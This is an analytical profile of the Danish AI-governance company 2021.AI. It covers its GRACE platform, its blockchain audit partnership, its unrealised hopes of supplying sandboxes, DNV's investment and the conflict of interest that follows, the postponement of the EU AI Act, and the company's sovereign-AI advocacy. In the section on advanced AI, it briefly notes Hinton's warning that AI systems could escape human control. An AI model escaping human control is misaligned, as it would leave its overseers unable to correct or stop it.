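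The closest thing to a documented case is a partnership with Concordium, a blockchain company founded by Saxo Bank co-founder Lars Seier Christensen. 2021.AI connected GRACE to Concordium's blockchain to validate data and create audit trails, according to Concordium's *2021.ai* (2023). A blockchain is a shared ledger whose past entries are very hard to change, so an auditor could use it to check that nobody had later altered a model's records, but not that the records were originally accurate.

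### The hope of supplying sandboxes

Munck also saw an opportunity in regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings in which companies can test new AI systems with guidance from an authority. The EU AI Act requires member states to provide them. In *The power of AI unleashed*, he said that no supplier had yet delivered one and that 2021.AI could provide "the full sandbox", including a machine learning platform for testing. He called this a clear priority because an authority that chose 2021.AI would show other buyers that the company's governance tools worked. He expected small and medium-sized companies to use sandboxes for innovation and advice.

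There is no sign that 2021.AI ever supplied a sandbox. Its homepage in late 2026 advertises security, chat, development tools and governance, but not sandboxes. Munck may have overestimated how much software an authority would need. Companies enter a sandbox mainly to learn from the regulator how the law applies to their product, and many already have somewhere to test it.

### DNV's investment

In August 2024 the company raised DKK 28 million (€3.6 million) in a bridge round, a smaller investment meant to fund it until a larger one. DNV Ventures led the round and existing investors joined, according to *2021.AI secures 28M DKK investment in bridge round led by DNV Ventures* (2024). DNV Ventures belongs to DNV, a Norwegian company that assesses ship designs, wind farms and pipelines and certifies other companies' work in more than 100 countries.

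DNV wanted to do the same for AI. Frank Børre Pedersen, its director of digital assurance, said that 2021.AI could help it "fast-track this work" and strengthen its position in AI assurance and certification. DNV planned to examine both how companies develop AI and how the finished systems perform in tests. GRACE could help with the first, since it records the development process. Nermina Ek, an investment director at DNV Ventures, said that the fund had screened more than 300 companies in the field. Investors usually praise the companies they invest in, but DNV did back its judgement with its own money, and few other outsiders have assessed 2021.AI.

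The investment also creates a possible conflict of interest. If a client prepares its records with GRACE and then asks DNV to certify its AI system, DNV would be judging evidence prepared with a tool in which it has a financial interest. The announcement does not explain how DNV would keep its roles as investor and certifier separate.

Munck said the bridge round would fund sales and marketing ahead of a "major funding round in Q1 2025". That round probably did not happen, since Tech.eu still listed the bridge round as the latest investment on 21 September 2026. Tech.eu's database is incomplete, but 2021.AI has announced its smaller rounds and would probably have announced a large one. Munck had previously forecast larger rounds for 2019 and early 2021.

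### The company in 2026

Munck is still chief executive, ten years after founding the company. *About us* lists Søndergaard as chairman of the board and Michael Sauer and Kåre Helle as its other members. Danny Lange and the vice chair, Kathrine Stampe Andersen, were still on the board in February 2024, according to *AI Risk Management og Responsible AI* (2024), the company's slides for a Danish finance seminar.

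By its own figures, 2021.AI has become slightly smaller. It reported more than 80 employees in January 2019, more than 75 in February 2024 and more than 65 in 2026. The number of projects it claims rose from over 70 in 2024 to over 110 in 2026. Funnelfeedr's *2021.ai ApS*, an entry in a sales database, gives only 23 employees. That number may cover only the Danish company, since the 2024 slides list offices in San Diego, London, Kyiv and Warsaw as well as Copenhagen. It could also be wrong, since such databases often count the profiles they can find online.

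2021.AI does not include revenue or profit in its announcements. In 2024 Munck mentioned "positive results for 2023", which could mean a profit or just a good year. The company's annual accounts, filed in Denmark's public register under the number 37836303, are a better way to check his remark than the company's own publications.

### The postponement of the AI Act

In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, the part of the law that matters most to this business. The duties were due to apply from 2 August. An amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

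The main reason was that technical standards were late. The law sets general requirements, and standards turn them into procedures a company can follow. According to a Council of the EU document, the Commission feared that companies and public authorities would face much higher costs without them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the EU also extended the simplified documentation to small mid-caps, companies somewhat too large to count as small or medium-sized.

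Both changes weaken the sales argument that regulation makes governance software necessary. A client that expected to need its files in August 2026 can delay the purchase for 16 months, and more companies can manage with a simpler file. Munck had warned of the general danger, saying that "if you are too far ahead of the markets, it becomes expensive". 2021.AI launched its governance module in April 2019, more than eight years before the main duties will apply.

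Demand continued despite the delay because GDPR and parts of the AI Act already apply, and a large organisation may need more than a year to find and assess all its systems. Late standards also hurt suppliers, who cannot build reliable compliance checks for unfinished procedures. If the standards arrive before the new dates, 2021.AI will know more clearly what to build.

### European control and advanced AI

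By 2026 the company was also promoting sovereign AI, which means that an organisation or country controls its own AI and data and does not depend on foreign suppliers. In April it announced a partnership with Artefact, a data consultancy, in *Artefact and 2021.AI announce strategic partnership to advance sovereign AI in Europe* (2026). The Danish foreign ministry had helped bring the two companies together.

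A week later, in *Sovereignty Is the Prerequisite for Responsible AI in Denmark*, Munck and Jørgensen (2026) argued that Denmark cannot hold AI systems to account, or correct their errors, if foreign companies set the terms for using them. Morten Jørgensen is the chief commercial officer of Sentia, an IT hosting company. He and Munck recommend that public bodies at least use a European platform, preferably one hosted in Denmark, and choose according to how critical or sensitive each task is. The last point is sensible, because a tool that drafts newsletters needs less protection than one that handles patient records.

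The article is less convincing on cost. Munck and Jørgensen call it a misconception that sovereignty is too expensive, but they offer no figures, and both of their companies sell what they recommend. Local hosting also solves only part of the problem, because a Danish authority that keeps its data and logs in Denmark still depends on an American company if that company supplies the model.

In September, Munck (2026) wrote more urgently in *The Wave Is Here. Europe Is Not Ready* that most European organisations run AI on American infrastructure with American models. He said that they cannot see what happens to their data, that the supplier can change a model's behaviour without warning, and that they have no replacement if the supplier withdraws the service. He said he heard about this dependence every week from defence organisations, government agencies and large companies.

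The same essay contains his clearest statement on the risks of advanced AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI. Munck agrees with him that competition pushes companies to release systems before they are ready, and describes "a race with no agreed rules and no agreed finish line". He also expects that AI will at some point think in place of people and that companies will have every economic incentive to let it.

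Munck sees the main danger as a few companies or governments gaining enormous power, "not a robot apocalypse." Hinton also worries about concentrated power, but he has repeatedly warned that AI systems could escape human control, a risk Munck leaves out. Munck's solution is for Europe to build its own infrastructure. That would reduce its dependence on American suppliers, but it would not slow the race he describes and could add another competitor.

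2021.AI's own sales pitch in late 2026 is more modest. The company now offers products for AI agents, systems that use other software to carry out tasks in several steps, though it explains little on its homepage about how it governs them. In its main fourth-quarter campaign, it offers secure AI chat for less than €2 per user, including automatic registration and monitoring.
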